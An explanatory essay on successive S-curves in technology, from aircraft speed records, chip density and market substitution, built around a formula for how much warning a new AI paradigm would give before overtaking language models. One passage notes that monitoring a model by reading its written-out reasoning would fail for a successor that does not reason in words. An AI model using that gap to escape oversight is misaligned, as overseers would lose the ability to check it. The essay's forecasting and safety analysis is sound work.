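# Successive S-curves in AI progress and how much warning a new paradigm gives

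## What successive S-curves are and what counts as warning

The speed record for piloted aircraft rose through a succession of engine types, and many technologies improve in a similar way. Propeller aircraft with piston engines raised the official record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in April 1939. Progress had slowed by then. The record rose by 177 km/h in the four years after November 1927, but by only 46 km/h in the four and a half years after October 1934. The fastest level flight by a piston-engined aeroplane, in 2017, reached 855 km/h, only 100 km/h above the 1939 record.

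Jets took the record in November 1945, when a British Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h, and had raised it to 2,681 km/h by 1962. Two American aircraft with a hybrid engine, part turbojet and part ramjet, set the last two marks, 3,332 km/h in 1965 and 3,530 km/h in 1976. (A turbojet squeezes the incoming air with a spinning compressor before burning fuel in it. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's own speed to squeeze the air.)

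The air speed record has stood since 1976, when the Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird flew at Mach 3.3 (3.3 times the speed of sound), according to *Eldon Joersz* (2016) from FAI, the international body that keeps air records. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay on AI forecasting, attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. The later history of fast flight supports that explanation. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Need for Speed* lists an uncrewed NASA craft, the X-43, that reached Mach 9.8 in 2004 with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. Yet half a century after the Blackbird's record, one of the companies working on fast aircraft hopes its next drone will pass Mach 2, Trevithick (2026) reports in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*. A flat record may mean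 that nobody wants to pay for the next method, even where physics allows one.

AI progress can be read as a single long trend, if one tracks only the best performance to date, or as a series of overlapping curves, if one tracks each basic method separately. In the second reading, each curve starts below the last and later passes it. Which reading fits recent AI data is in dispute. If the second does, the method that will lead in a few years may already exist and look unimpressive.

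### Paradigms, curves and jumps

A paradigm is a basic method of building a technology, with its own way of improving and its own limits. Propellers driven by piston engines are one paradigm, and turbojets are another. The boundary between paradigms is partly a matter of judgement. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the official entry for the SR-71's 1976 flight, puts the aircraft in the turbojet group, while Speed Record Club's *Outright Air Speed Records* calls its engine a turbo-ramjet. Anyone counting S-curves must first decide how different two methods have to be to count as separate paradigms. The incumbent is the paradigm that currently performs best, and a challenger is one that may replace it.

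An S-curve is performance that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off near a ceiling. The usual formula for it is the logistic function, which *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) fits to counts of patents:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(t-a)/b}}$$

Here *y* is the level reached at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling. The midpoint, *a*, is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and climbs fastest. The parameter *b* sets how long the climb takes. Getting from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4 times *b*, or 22 years if *b* is five years. Well before the midpoint, the curve is nearly exponential and *K* and *a* affect it only in combination, so nobody can work out a young method's ceiling from its early results.

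The horizontal axis of an S-curve can show effort instead of calendar dates. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve* uses effort, which may mean time or money. A method that needs a fixed amount of research to mature will do so in fewer years if people spend money on that research faster.

*The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. After a breakthrough, the curve flattens because people use the best new ideas first, and each further gain costs more until they reach the next barrier. Ayres's best data come from oil refining. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its successors in 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each improved performance by between a fifth and about a third.

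The record curve is the best performance that any paradigm has reached by each date. The crossover is the date when a challenger first outperforms the incumbent on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because a challenger may lead on speed for years while trailing on fuel, price or range. Some modellers add the curves together instead of taking the best one. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), for example, fits the history of AI with a sum of logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and growth rate.

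A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The research group AI Impacts has looked for such jumps in many technologies. Its *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years in the official speed record, made in March 1956 by a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2. The record had risen by about 16 mph a year since 1903. The Delta 2 beat the previous mark by 310 mph, or more than 19 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the six months or so since the previous mark leaves a jump of 19 years.

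A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a jump in level. In 1956, the level jumped and the rate also rose. AI Impacts gives a rate of 129 mph a year up to 1965, but this includes the jump because it is measured from the record before the Delta 2. Measured from the Delta 2's flight, the rate is about 103 mph a year, still about six times the earlier rate.

By the same arithmetic, the switch from propellers to jets produced only a small jump, of about four years. The Meteor of 1945 beat the piston record of 1939 by 137 mph, which is ten and a half years of progress at the pre-war average of 13 mph a year, but six and a half years had passed, much of it wartime. The largest jump came a decade later, between two aircraft that both had turbojets. By then, in 1956, the shape of the aircraft had changed. Near the speed of sound, as Ayres explains, turbulence grows sharply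 and the power needed rises out of proportion, and designers were learning to build airframes that could get through this range. Changes of design and jumps in performance are separate events, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Some jumps come from a threshold effect, in which nobody can use the challenger until it passes a minimum on some other dimension. Ayres gives the example of steel. Turning pig iron into steel in bulk takes temperatures above about 1,540°C, so raising a furnace from 1,300 to 1,350°C brought little benefit, while raising it from 1,500 to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible. Large-scale steelmaking could therefore arrive suddenly even if furnaces improved gradually.

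### Four dates

How much warning a challenger gives depends on the two events one measures between. Four dates matter:

1. the first working demonstration;
2. the first recognisable rivalry, when a well-informed observer could tell that the challenger was a serious rival;
3. the crossover;
4. dominance in use, when most users have switched. This is market substitution, which one measures by share and not by performance.

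Warning time is the interval between the second date and the third.

For the turbojet, the first date is August 1939, when a jet aircraft first flew, four months after piston engines set their last outright speed record. The second date is harder to fix. According to Plane & Pilot's *Swept Wings*, aeronautical engineers had worked out by the early 1940s that the propeller was a main obstacle to higher speed, because of limits on how fast it can spin, and that jets would remove that obstacle. The official crossover came in November 1945. Pan American did not open its Boeing 707 service from New York to Paris until October 1958, so jets cannot have dominated passenger travel much before then.

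| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First jet flight, August 1939 | Official crossover, November 1945 | 6 years |
| Engineers expect jets to win, early 1940s | Official crossover, November 1945 | roughly 3 to 5 years |
| Engineers expect jets to win, early 1940s | Secret German jet flight above the 1939 record, 1944 | roughly 1 to 4 years |
| First jet flight, August 1939 | Jet airliners on the Atlantic, October 1958 | 19 years |

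One could cite the last row to argue that new paradigms give ample notice, or the third to argue the opposite, even though both rows describe the same engine. The third row also depends on who had access to the information. The German flight, in a steep dive at about 1,004 km/h, was a war secret, and a rocket-powered Messerschmitt had already secretly reached the same speed in October 1941. Someone who followed only the official list would have learned of the crossover after the war.

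The second date is the weak point in any measurement of warning, because it depends on a judgement about who could have recognised what. Ayres holds that specialists foresee most breakthroughs and that outsiders do not. His example is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, working in different cities, filed their claims on the same day in 1876, which suggests that people who knew telegraphy could see it coming. But specialists also predict breakthroughs that fail to arrive. Because the hydrogen bomb followed so quickly on the first atomic bombs, most scientists at first assumed that a fusion power plant would be little harder to build than a fission one. In 1987 Ayres put it several decades into the twenty-first century. He misjudged chess, however, writing that progress had slowed and that nobody was predicting any more when computers would catch the best players. IBM's Deep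 Blue beat the world champion ten years later. A fair second date has to be one at which an observer could have distinguished the eventual winner from technologies that looked promising but, like fusion power, failed to arrive as expected, and hindsight makes that look easier than it was.

### Kuhn, Foster and Kurzweil

The word "paradigm" comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, solve the puzzles it raises, and abandon it only when failures have piled up and a rival is available. Kuhn doubted that rival frameworks could be scored on a neutral scale. But engineers can compare rival technologies directly, for example by flying two aircraft over the same course, and talk of a crossover makes sense only because they can.

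Richard Foster brought the S-curve into business strategy in 1986. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his explanation of its shape. At first, researchers on a new technology are mostly exploring, and much of what they try fails, so measured performance hardly improves. Then they begin to exploit what they have learned, and gains come quickly. Eventually the technology nears physical or architectural limits. But Gans and colleagues point out that if the curve results from decisions about when to stop exploring, it is not a fixed property of the technology, and different decisions will produce different curves. Two electric-car firms, Better Place and Tesla, both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the battery largely as it was and built stations for swapping it, while Tesla kept developing it, starting with an expensive sports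 car. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. An observer who judged the battery by those results would have badly underrated it, since battery costs fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2018.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the idea of successive S-curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that 1,000 dollars bought across 49 machines of the twentieth century. He counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit, so speed per dollar keeps growing exponentially. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, so growth sped up without a sudden jump in speed per dollar.

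In Kurzweil's account of computing, each new paradigm arrives on time, but in other technologies the next one often has not. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023) collects eleven data series, from tractor efficiency to bridge spans, and finds 18 plateaus that last 21 years on average, about as long as the average period of progress. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and some had outside causes, such as the Second World War. Even so, they make it hard to treat the next curve as guaranteed. Kurzweil's measure, computing per dollar, is very broad and reflects many kinds of improvement, which may be why its record has so few gaps.

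Kurzweil also wrote that the time a paradigm shift takes halves every decade, which would affect how much warning a new paradigm gives. If that were right, intervals from the jet age would always be too long to be a good guide to AI.

### Language models and the time that preparation takes

The incumbent paradigm in AI is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which training tunes to improve its output. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. As developers increase compute, the amount of text and the size of the network, the model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly and fairly predictably, by a roughly constant fraction each time compute is multiplied by a given amount. Performance on useful tasks also tends to rise,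 though less regularly. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Astral Codex Ten counts among the unknowns of AI forecasting why the relation between compute and error holds and whether it might stop.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* contrasts two researchers who expect a different method to overtake LLMs. Yann LeCun thinks the first AI with general, human-level ability may still come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but not from LLMs. Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The two forecasts differ on where one paradigm ends and the next begins, so an observer who watches for one kind of successor could miss the other.

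The interval matters for AI safety because preparations take time and many of them work for only one paradigm. Legislators need years to write a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Developers who check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers could not do this with a successor that did not reason in words. Rules that identify dangerous models by training compute would miss a model that reached the same ability with a hundredth of the compute. With five years' warning, people could rebuild these measures for the new paradigm while it was still weak, but with two months they would have to rely on existing measures that did not depend on LLMs.

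## How overlapping curves combine and what sets the length of the warning

Whether people get five years' notice of a new paradigm or two months depends mainly on how far behind the challenger is when they notice it and how fast it is catching up. In an invented example, the incumbent's performance doubles every year, while the challenger's quadruples every year but starts 64-fold behind. Since 64 is six doublings and the challenger gains one doubling a year, it draws level after six years. How the two methods combine determines what an observer sees during those six years.

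### Maximum, sum and product

If the methods are rivals and users pick whichever performs better, the record curve is the maximum of the two. The record doubles every year for six years and quadruples every year after that. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, it is a straight line that becomes steeper after year six. A plot of the record alone shows no trace of the challenger before then. The record doesn't jump when the challenger overtakes, because the higher of two unbroken curves is also unbroken. A jump would require something else, such as a threshold or a challenger that its developers keep secret.

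If the methods contribute separately to a total, as farms and factories do to an economy's output, their contributions add up and the total's growth rate rises gradually. In the example, the challenger supplies 1.5 per cent of the total at the start, 20 per cent in year four and half in year six. The total grows by 1.02 doublings a year at the start, 1.2 in year four and 1.5 in year six. An observer who watches only the total has to pick out a small change in its growth rate, while one who measures the challenger separately can see it quadrupling from the first year.

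If one method builds on the other, their effects multiply and their growth rates add. The combination in the example grows by three doublings a year, or eightfold, from the start, with no corner or crossover. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) apply this model to LLMs in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They multiply the ability of the basic model by a factor for reasoning, which is further training that teaches the model to work through a problem in steps, on the grounds that reasoning needs a strong model underneath it. A method of this kind never has to catch up with the incumbent, because developers apply it to the best existing system as soon as it works. So the time before a crossover is a useful measure of warning only when the new method competes with the incumbent.

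Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses one formula that covers all three cases. It combines two quantities, *x* and *y*, with an exponent *a*:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, this is the sum. As *a* grows large, it approaches the maximum. As *a* falls towards zero, it approaches a multiple of the square root of *xy*, which has the same shape on a logarithmic scale as the product, except that the growth rates average instead of adding. The exponent controls how sharp the bend is. With *a* at 1, the growth rate in the example takes 6.3 years to move from 10 to 90 per cent of the way from the old rate to the new one.

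Hanson fitted the formula to estimates of world output since two million BC. The exponent was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, where each helped the other grow. In the invented example, those exponents would spread the bend over 2.6 years and 67 years respectively. The data give little basis for choosing between forms, because a plain sum of four exponentials with the same number of adjustable parameters fits with an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 for Hanson's preferred model.

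### How curves that level off can add up to a steady trend

Exponential growth in the example never stops, but real methods level off. Together, they can still produce the steady exponential growth that Kurzweil described if successors arrive on time and each raises performance by a similar multiple.

Computer chips are the best-documented case. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three years or more. A tenfold rise every nine years is 3.3 doublings, or one every 33 months, which is also the doubling time they get by fitting a single exponential to the data from 1973 on. If the waves had come twelve years apart instead of nine, the doubling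 time would have been 43 months, and if the waves had stopped, density would have stayed flat.

The six-wave model fits better than the exponential even on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. But Burg and Ausubel found the waves with an algorithm that looks for steep rises followed by flat stretches and prefers flat stretches where it has a choice, so some of the regularity may come from the method. The midpoints of the waves are also unevenly spaced, 6 to 11 years apart. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues more generally that innovations vary in size and speed of adoption, so stacked S-curves should produce irregular fluctuations around the trend rather than a clean cycle. A trend without visible steps may therefore still consist of many curves.

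A product of S-curves still needs new curves to keep growing. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With four curves, the product at first grows four times as fast as any one of them would. As each curve passes its midpoint and levels off, the product's growth rate falls, from about four times a single curve's initial rate to three, two, one and finally zero. On a logarithmic scale, the line flattens throughout. After the last midpoint, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling and has little left to gain.

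The theorem assumes that all four methods grow from the start. Ge and colleagues model reasoning in LLMs with a factor that stays at 1 until the new method exists and then rises to a ceiling. Such factors can produce a steady exponential as long as people keep inventing new methods at regular intervals.

### The warning formula

For rivals that both grow exponentially, the length of the warning follows in two steps. Let the incumbent grow at rate $g_I$ and the challenger at the faster rate $g_C$, and let *R* be the incumbent's performance divided by the challenger's. From a starting value $R_0$, this ratio shrinks as the challenger catches up:

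$$R(t) = R_0 \, e^{-(g_C - g_I)t}$$

The crossover comes when *R* reaches 1. If observers notice the challenger when the ratio has fallen to *N*, the time they have left, *W*, is

$$W = \frac{\ln N}{g_C - g_I}$$

The warning, in years, is the number of doublings by which the challenger is behind when people notice it, divided by the number it gains each year. In the example, the challenger comes within a factor of four, or two doublings, in year four, so people who notice it only then have two years left. If it instead gained ten doublings a year, people who noticed it with the same gap left would have about ten weeks, and the whole 64-fold gap would close in about seven months.

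| Gap when people notice | Challenger gains 1 doubling a year | Gains 3 a year | Gains 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| 4-fold | 2 years | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 64-fold | 6 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| 1,024-fold | 10 years | 3 years 4 months | 1 year |

The starting gap does not appear in the formula, but it caps the warning because nobody can notice a method before it exists. The warning depends on the logarithm of the gap at which an observer notices the challenger, so better vigilance has a limited effect. Spotting the challenger at a 64-fold gap instead of a 4-fold gap triples the warning, but requires recognising a method that looks sixteen times less impressive. Slowing the challenger's gains to a third of their speed also triples the warning.

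Rapid gains also make infrequent testing risky. If the challenger gains ten doublings a year on the incumbent, it gains 32-fold between tests six months apart. It could be 16-fold behind at one test and twofold ahead at the next.

The formula assumes that both growth rates are constant. If they vary, the challenger still has to close the same gap, measured in doublings, between being noticed and crossing over, but the time this takes will change. A stalling incumbent shortens the warning. If the incumbent in the example stopped improving in year four, the challenger would gain on it by two doublings a year instead of one, and would cross over after one year instead of two. A plateau may also prompt people to look for alternatives earlier, which would lengthen the warning.

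Economists and engineers have long used the same mathematics for market substitution. Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) sets out Fisher and Pry's model, in which the ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's grows exponentially. The logarithm of that ratio therefore rises in a straight line over time, and the new technology's share follows a logistic curve. Fisher and Pry define the takeover time as the time the share takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The rise from 10 to 50 per cent takes half that time, which is the result the warning formula gives when *N* equals 9.

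Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions includes takeover times of 10.5 years for one steelmaking process replacing another and 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural. Their model fitted most of the list closely. The main exceptions were in the rubber data, because of the large wartime effort to promote synthetic rubber. Peterka explains the good fit by arguing that an established technology must on average pay for its own growth, so its market share changes at a rate that depends on its costs. These takeover times are a poor stand-in for warning time, because a challenger with heavy outside funding does not face that limit and because market share can lag far behind performance.

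### How a threshold turns steady progress into a jump

Suppose now that a threshold, such as a minimum range, keeps the challenger out of use until year eight. By then the incumbent has risen from 1 to 256, and the challenger from 1/64 to 1,024. The challenger enters use at four times the incumbent's level, so although both methods have improved steadily, the record jumps by two doublings, which is two years of the incumbent's progress.

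The size of the jump depends on how long the threshold holds the challenger back after it has silently drawn level. If that delay is *D* years, the jump *J*, in years of the incumbent's progress, is

$$J = \frac{(g_C - g_I)\,D}{g_I}$$

In the example, the challenger gains one doubling a year, the delay is two years, and the incumbent makes one doubling a year, so *J* is two. If the challenger gained ten doublings a year, the same delay would produce a jump of about a million-fold, or twenty years of progress. A slow incumbent also makes the jump larger when measured in years of progress. If the incumbent doubled only once a decade and the challenger still gained one doubling a year on it, the jump would again be four-fold but would equal twenty years of progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) finds this pattern in transatlantic flight and long-range missiles.

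How one measures the earlier trend matters as much. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* allows a researcher to treat past progress as linear or exponential, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. If the trend in the example is treated as exponential, the jump equals two years of progress at the earlier rate. A linear trend uses the incumbent's average gain over the eight years, about 32 units a year, so the same jump of 768 units equals 24 years of progress.

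The amount of warning before a threshold depends on what people measure. In the example, someone who follows laboratory results will notice the challenger in year four, when it is four-fold behind, and will have four years before it enters use, while someone who follows only products on sale will have no warning. The date of entry may also be predictable. If the challenger needs 16 times its present range, and its range doubles every two years, it will be usable in eight years.

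### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate early

All of this assumes that the challenger keeps growing until it overtakes the incumbent, which it will not do if its ceiling is too low. The table shows how late a ceiling becomes visible by comparing two logistic curves. Both start at 1 and almost double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
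|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 |
| 12 | 98 | 804 |

In year three the curves differ by 6 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. They are even harder to tell apart if the growth rate is uncertain, because raising the lower curve's initial growth rate by about 3 per cent brings the two within 2 per cent of each other up to year three. Even with that adjustment, one is about eight times the other by year twelve.

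Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use the logistic equation to explain why early data can show the growth rate but not the ceiling. In this equation, growth at each moment is proportional to the present level, *y*, multiplied by a braking term, 1 − *y*/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *K*, the braking term is close to 1 whatever *K* is, so the ceiling has little effect on early growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reaches the same result numerically. Fitting a logistic curve to data from only the early and middle stages leaves an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings.

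Perfect data would identify the ceiling if the curve were known to be exactly logistic, but the brake on growth may work differently. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves in which the brake has no effect until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Below that point, every curve is the same exponential, so no one could tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with unlimited error-free measurements. They also simulated two epidemics in populations with different immunity. The two epidemics had the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged widely.

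Software that fits S-curves tends to make them flatten too early and too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits often put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A paper from July 2020 predicted that the Covid-19 pandemic would end with 14.12 million infections, but the count had passed ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote a year later. The sum of logistic curves in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* deserves some suspicion for the same reason, since it uses data up to 2023 and puts the fastest point of the current wave of AI at around 2024.

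A visible slowdown is of limited use for predicting a peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's Covid-19 cases and found that slower growth in new infections was not enough to predict when they would peak, or whether they would peak at all under the measures in force. Growth rates are easier to estimate than dates. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the estimated doubling time for industry rose only from 6.3 years to 6.4, but the date at which industry would dominate moved from 2020 to 2060.

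The warning formula therefore produces false alarms. If an incumbent has levelled off at 150 and the two curves in the table are its challengers, both come within a factor of four of it between years five and six. The one with the ceiling of 1,000 overtakes it about two years later, and the other never does. A careful observer would have some evidence of the difference when the challengers come within that range, because the weaker one's growth rate has already fallen by more than a third. But a temporary setback could look the same.

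Knowledge from outside the curve, such as engineers' understanding of propellers in the early 1940s, is a better guide to where it will level off. Sandberg and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible about the process that produces the curve. In one test, they estimated a curve's ceiling from five noisy early measurements, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and their average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. Both averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because they had assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2.

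### What has to come from history

Arithmetic cannot supply the numbers that go into the formula. Peterka notes that a substitution model cannot predict the birth of a new technology, and the warning formula has the same limitation. Past changes of paradigm can at least show what values are usual for four quantities:

- **The starting gap** is the ratio between incumbent and challenger at the first working demonstration. It sets the longest warning that anyone could have had.
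- **The difference in growth rates** has to come from the years before the crossover, since a challenger often attracts more money once it is ahead.
- **The point of notice** is the gap at which well-informed people took the challenger seriously. The evidence for it is what they wrote at the time, including what they wrote about methods that later failed.
- **The presence of a threshold** determines whether the crossover in performance and the challenger's entry into use were the same event. Where they were not, one also needs to know how long the challenger was ahead before anyone could use it.

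## How rival technologies have overtaken one another

In the textbook picture, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves faster, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, tested this picture on 36 technologies in seven markets: lighting, computer memory, printers, monitors, data transfer, music recording and painkillers. They included every basic technology ever sold in each market, so the sample contains failures as well as successes. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) count as two technologies, while floppy disks and hard disks, which both store data magnetically, count as one.

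### How often a challenger comes from behind

Seventeen of the 36 technologies entered the market performing worse than the leader on the main measure on which they competed, such as light per watt for lamps or resolution for monitors. Only six of those 17 later overtook the leader, so the textbook pattern, in which a new technology starts behind and then pulls ahead, fits six of the 36. But the count depends on when the data end. LEDs had been on sale for almost three decades and were among the eleven that had not yet overtaken the leader, but they have since replaced most other lamps.

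The other 19 technologies already outperformed the leader when they first went on sale, so anyone who watched only products had no warning. But Sood and Tellis date a technology's entry from its first commercial product, and they found that researchers had often known the underlying principle for years or decades. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations, which typically took 15 to 40 years to go from invention to first practical use. Nuclear power took 16 years, from Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago to the first American power station in 1958.

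Most inventions never get that far. In the nineteenth century, American inventors patented more than a thousand devices to catch sparks from steam locomotives, because the sparks set fire to forests and houses. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. Someone who follows laboratories and patents will learn of successful technologies long before they succeed, but will also see many that fail.

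Sood and Tellis found four cases in which a technology regained the lead in performance after losing it, two in lighting and two in computer memory. Gas-discharge lamps, which pass a current through gas at low pressure, hardly improved for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which use gas at high pressure. After almost twenty years, a large improvement gave gas-discharge lamps the lead again. Market leadership was more stable, and no technology in the sample regained it after losing it.

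Sood and Tellis also tried to predict overtaking from what an observer could know when a technology entered the market, such as its price, its order of arrival and the kind of firm that introduced it. Their statistical model identified 75 per cent of the technologies that went on to overtake the leader, and gave false alarms for 37 per cent of the rest. Its predicted dates were off by 3.6 years on average. When they updated the forecasts every year, false alarms fell to 15 per cent, but the model identified only 55 per cent of the overtakings and its average dating error rose to 6.1 years. These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold to balance missed overtakings against false alarms.

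### Long flat periods and sudden steps

The performance of most of these technologies stayed flat for long periods and then rose in large steps, rather than following an S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) introduced Step And Wait, a forecasting model built around this pattern, and applied it to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 technology-years of data.

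The model estimates how large the next step will be and how long it will take to arrive. If one leaves out outside influences, such as the number of rivals, the formula for the expected wait, *E(T)*, reduces to a weighted average:

$$E(T) = w\,\bar{T} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{Kn}{Kn + a - 1}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the technology's own average wait so far, $\mu$ is the typical wait across all technologies, and *n* is the number of steps the technology has taken. *K* and *a* are constants estimated from the data. The more steps a technology has taken, the more its own history affects the forecast. For a new challenger, *n* is zero and the forecast is the average for other technologies.

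Sood and colleagues tested the model by holding back the last five years of each series and comparing nine ways of predicting them. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.20 means a forecast is off by about a fifth. Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20, and assuming that nothing would change gave an error of 0.24. The three S-shaped curves in the test did worse than either, with errors of 0.27 to 0.31, and so did exponential growth, the form of Moore's law, with 0.45.

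Adding information about each technology's age and competitors cut Step And Wait's error to 0.13. Measured as a percentage of the level reached, however, the error rose from 5 to 7 per cent with the same information, compared with 6 per cent for assuming no change. Part of the model's success also came from five of the 25 cases in which its error was zero because it correctly predicted no improvement. It did badly when a technology improved quickly, which is when a warning would have been most useful. Its forecasts for LEDs and laser printers were off by a factor of about four, and none of the other methods came within a factor of three for LEDs.

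Because technologies improve in steps, it is hard to predict when one will overtake another, even when both average growth rates are known. By the model's estimates, a typical step raised resolution by about 65 per cent for liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) and about 46 per cent for the older cathode-ray tubes (CRTs), with three to four years between steps. On average, LCDs gained about 5 per cent a year on CRTs, so a single LCD step equalled about ten years of average gains. LCDs first passed CRTs in 1996, CRTs regained the lead for a few years, and LCDs passed them for good in 2001. Sony, then the leading maker, kept investing in CRTs after the first crossing. The warning formula in the previous section assumes smooth growth, so it is reliable only when the gap is several times larger than a typical step. When the gap is smaller, the next product could close it.

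Technologies introduced later improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them. This may have more to do with the kind of technology than with its date, so it may not support Kurzweil's claim that paradigm shifts are speeding up. Technologies in the same market tended to have similar steps and waits, and the oldest ones in the sample are batteries and lamps, while many of the newer ones are digital. A battery type introduced in 1980 and a lamp introduced in 1989 both improved much more slowly than magnetic storage, which dates from 1937.

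### How quickly a challenger takes over a market

Market share changes much more smoothly than performance. In symbols, the straight line in Fisher and Pry's model, for a challenger with market share *f*, is

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = c\,(t - t_h)$$

where $t_h$ is the date when it reaches half the market and *c* sets the speed. The takeover time, from 10 to 90 per cent, is ln 81 divided by *c*, because the ratio of new to old rises from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. Someone who notices the challenger at 5 per cent, when the ratio is 1:19, has ln 19 divided by *c* until it reaches half the market. Since ln 19 is 2.94 and ln 81 is 4.39, that is 67 per cent of the takeover time, or about two-thirds.

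Peterka and Fleck (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, reprint Fisher and Pry's 17 cases. The takeover times run from just over 8 years to 58, with a median of 26. These six cover the range:

| Replacement | Takeover time | From 5 per cent to half the market |
|---|---|---|
| Detergent for soap, Japan | 8 years | 5½ years |
| Basic-oxygen for open-hearth steelmaking | 10½ years | 7 years |
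| Synthetic for natural tyre fibres | 17½ years | 12 years |
| Titanium for lead and zinc paint pigments | 26 years | 17 years |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steelmaking | 42 years | 28 years |
| Synthetic for natural fibres | 58 years | 39 years |

Grubler assembled a much larger sample of 265 technological, economic and social changes in the United States, including the spread of literacy and of household appliances. Their takeover times averaged 41 years. In a sample of 117 changes that Grubler and colleagues had studied themselves, the average was 57.5 years. The most common range was 15 to 30 years, which means a technology would take 10 to 20 years to grow from a 5 per cent share to half the market. But takeover times ran from a few years to two or three centuries, a spread as wide as the average, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

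Neither list shows that replacements have become faster. Grubler holds that individual technologies spread no faster than they used to, and that society changes more quickly only because more of them are spreading at once. In Fisher and Pry's list, the speed of replacement evidently depended far more on the product than on the decade. Detergent reached half the American market in 1951, with a takeover time of under 9 years. Synthetic rubber reached the same point five years later, with a takeover time of 58 years.

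The regularity of these curves has impressed many forecasters. Peterka and Fleck report that Cesare Marchetti applied the model to energy and used pre-1940 data to reproduce oil's share of American energy use up to 1970 to within one per cent. But Nakicenovic (1985) took the method further in *Patterns of Change* and found that the shares of coal, oil, firewood and animal feed sometimes left their long-term curves for more than twenty years before returning, which would have misled anyone relying on the curves during those periods.

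*Convex drops in technological substitutions* (Dattée, 2017) reports that, in many cases, sales of the old technology drop suddenly and then tail off, rather than declining smoothly as the standard models predict. A forecaster who expects a smooth decline will overestimate how long the old technology has left.

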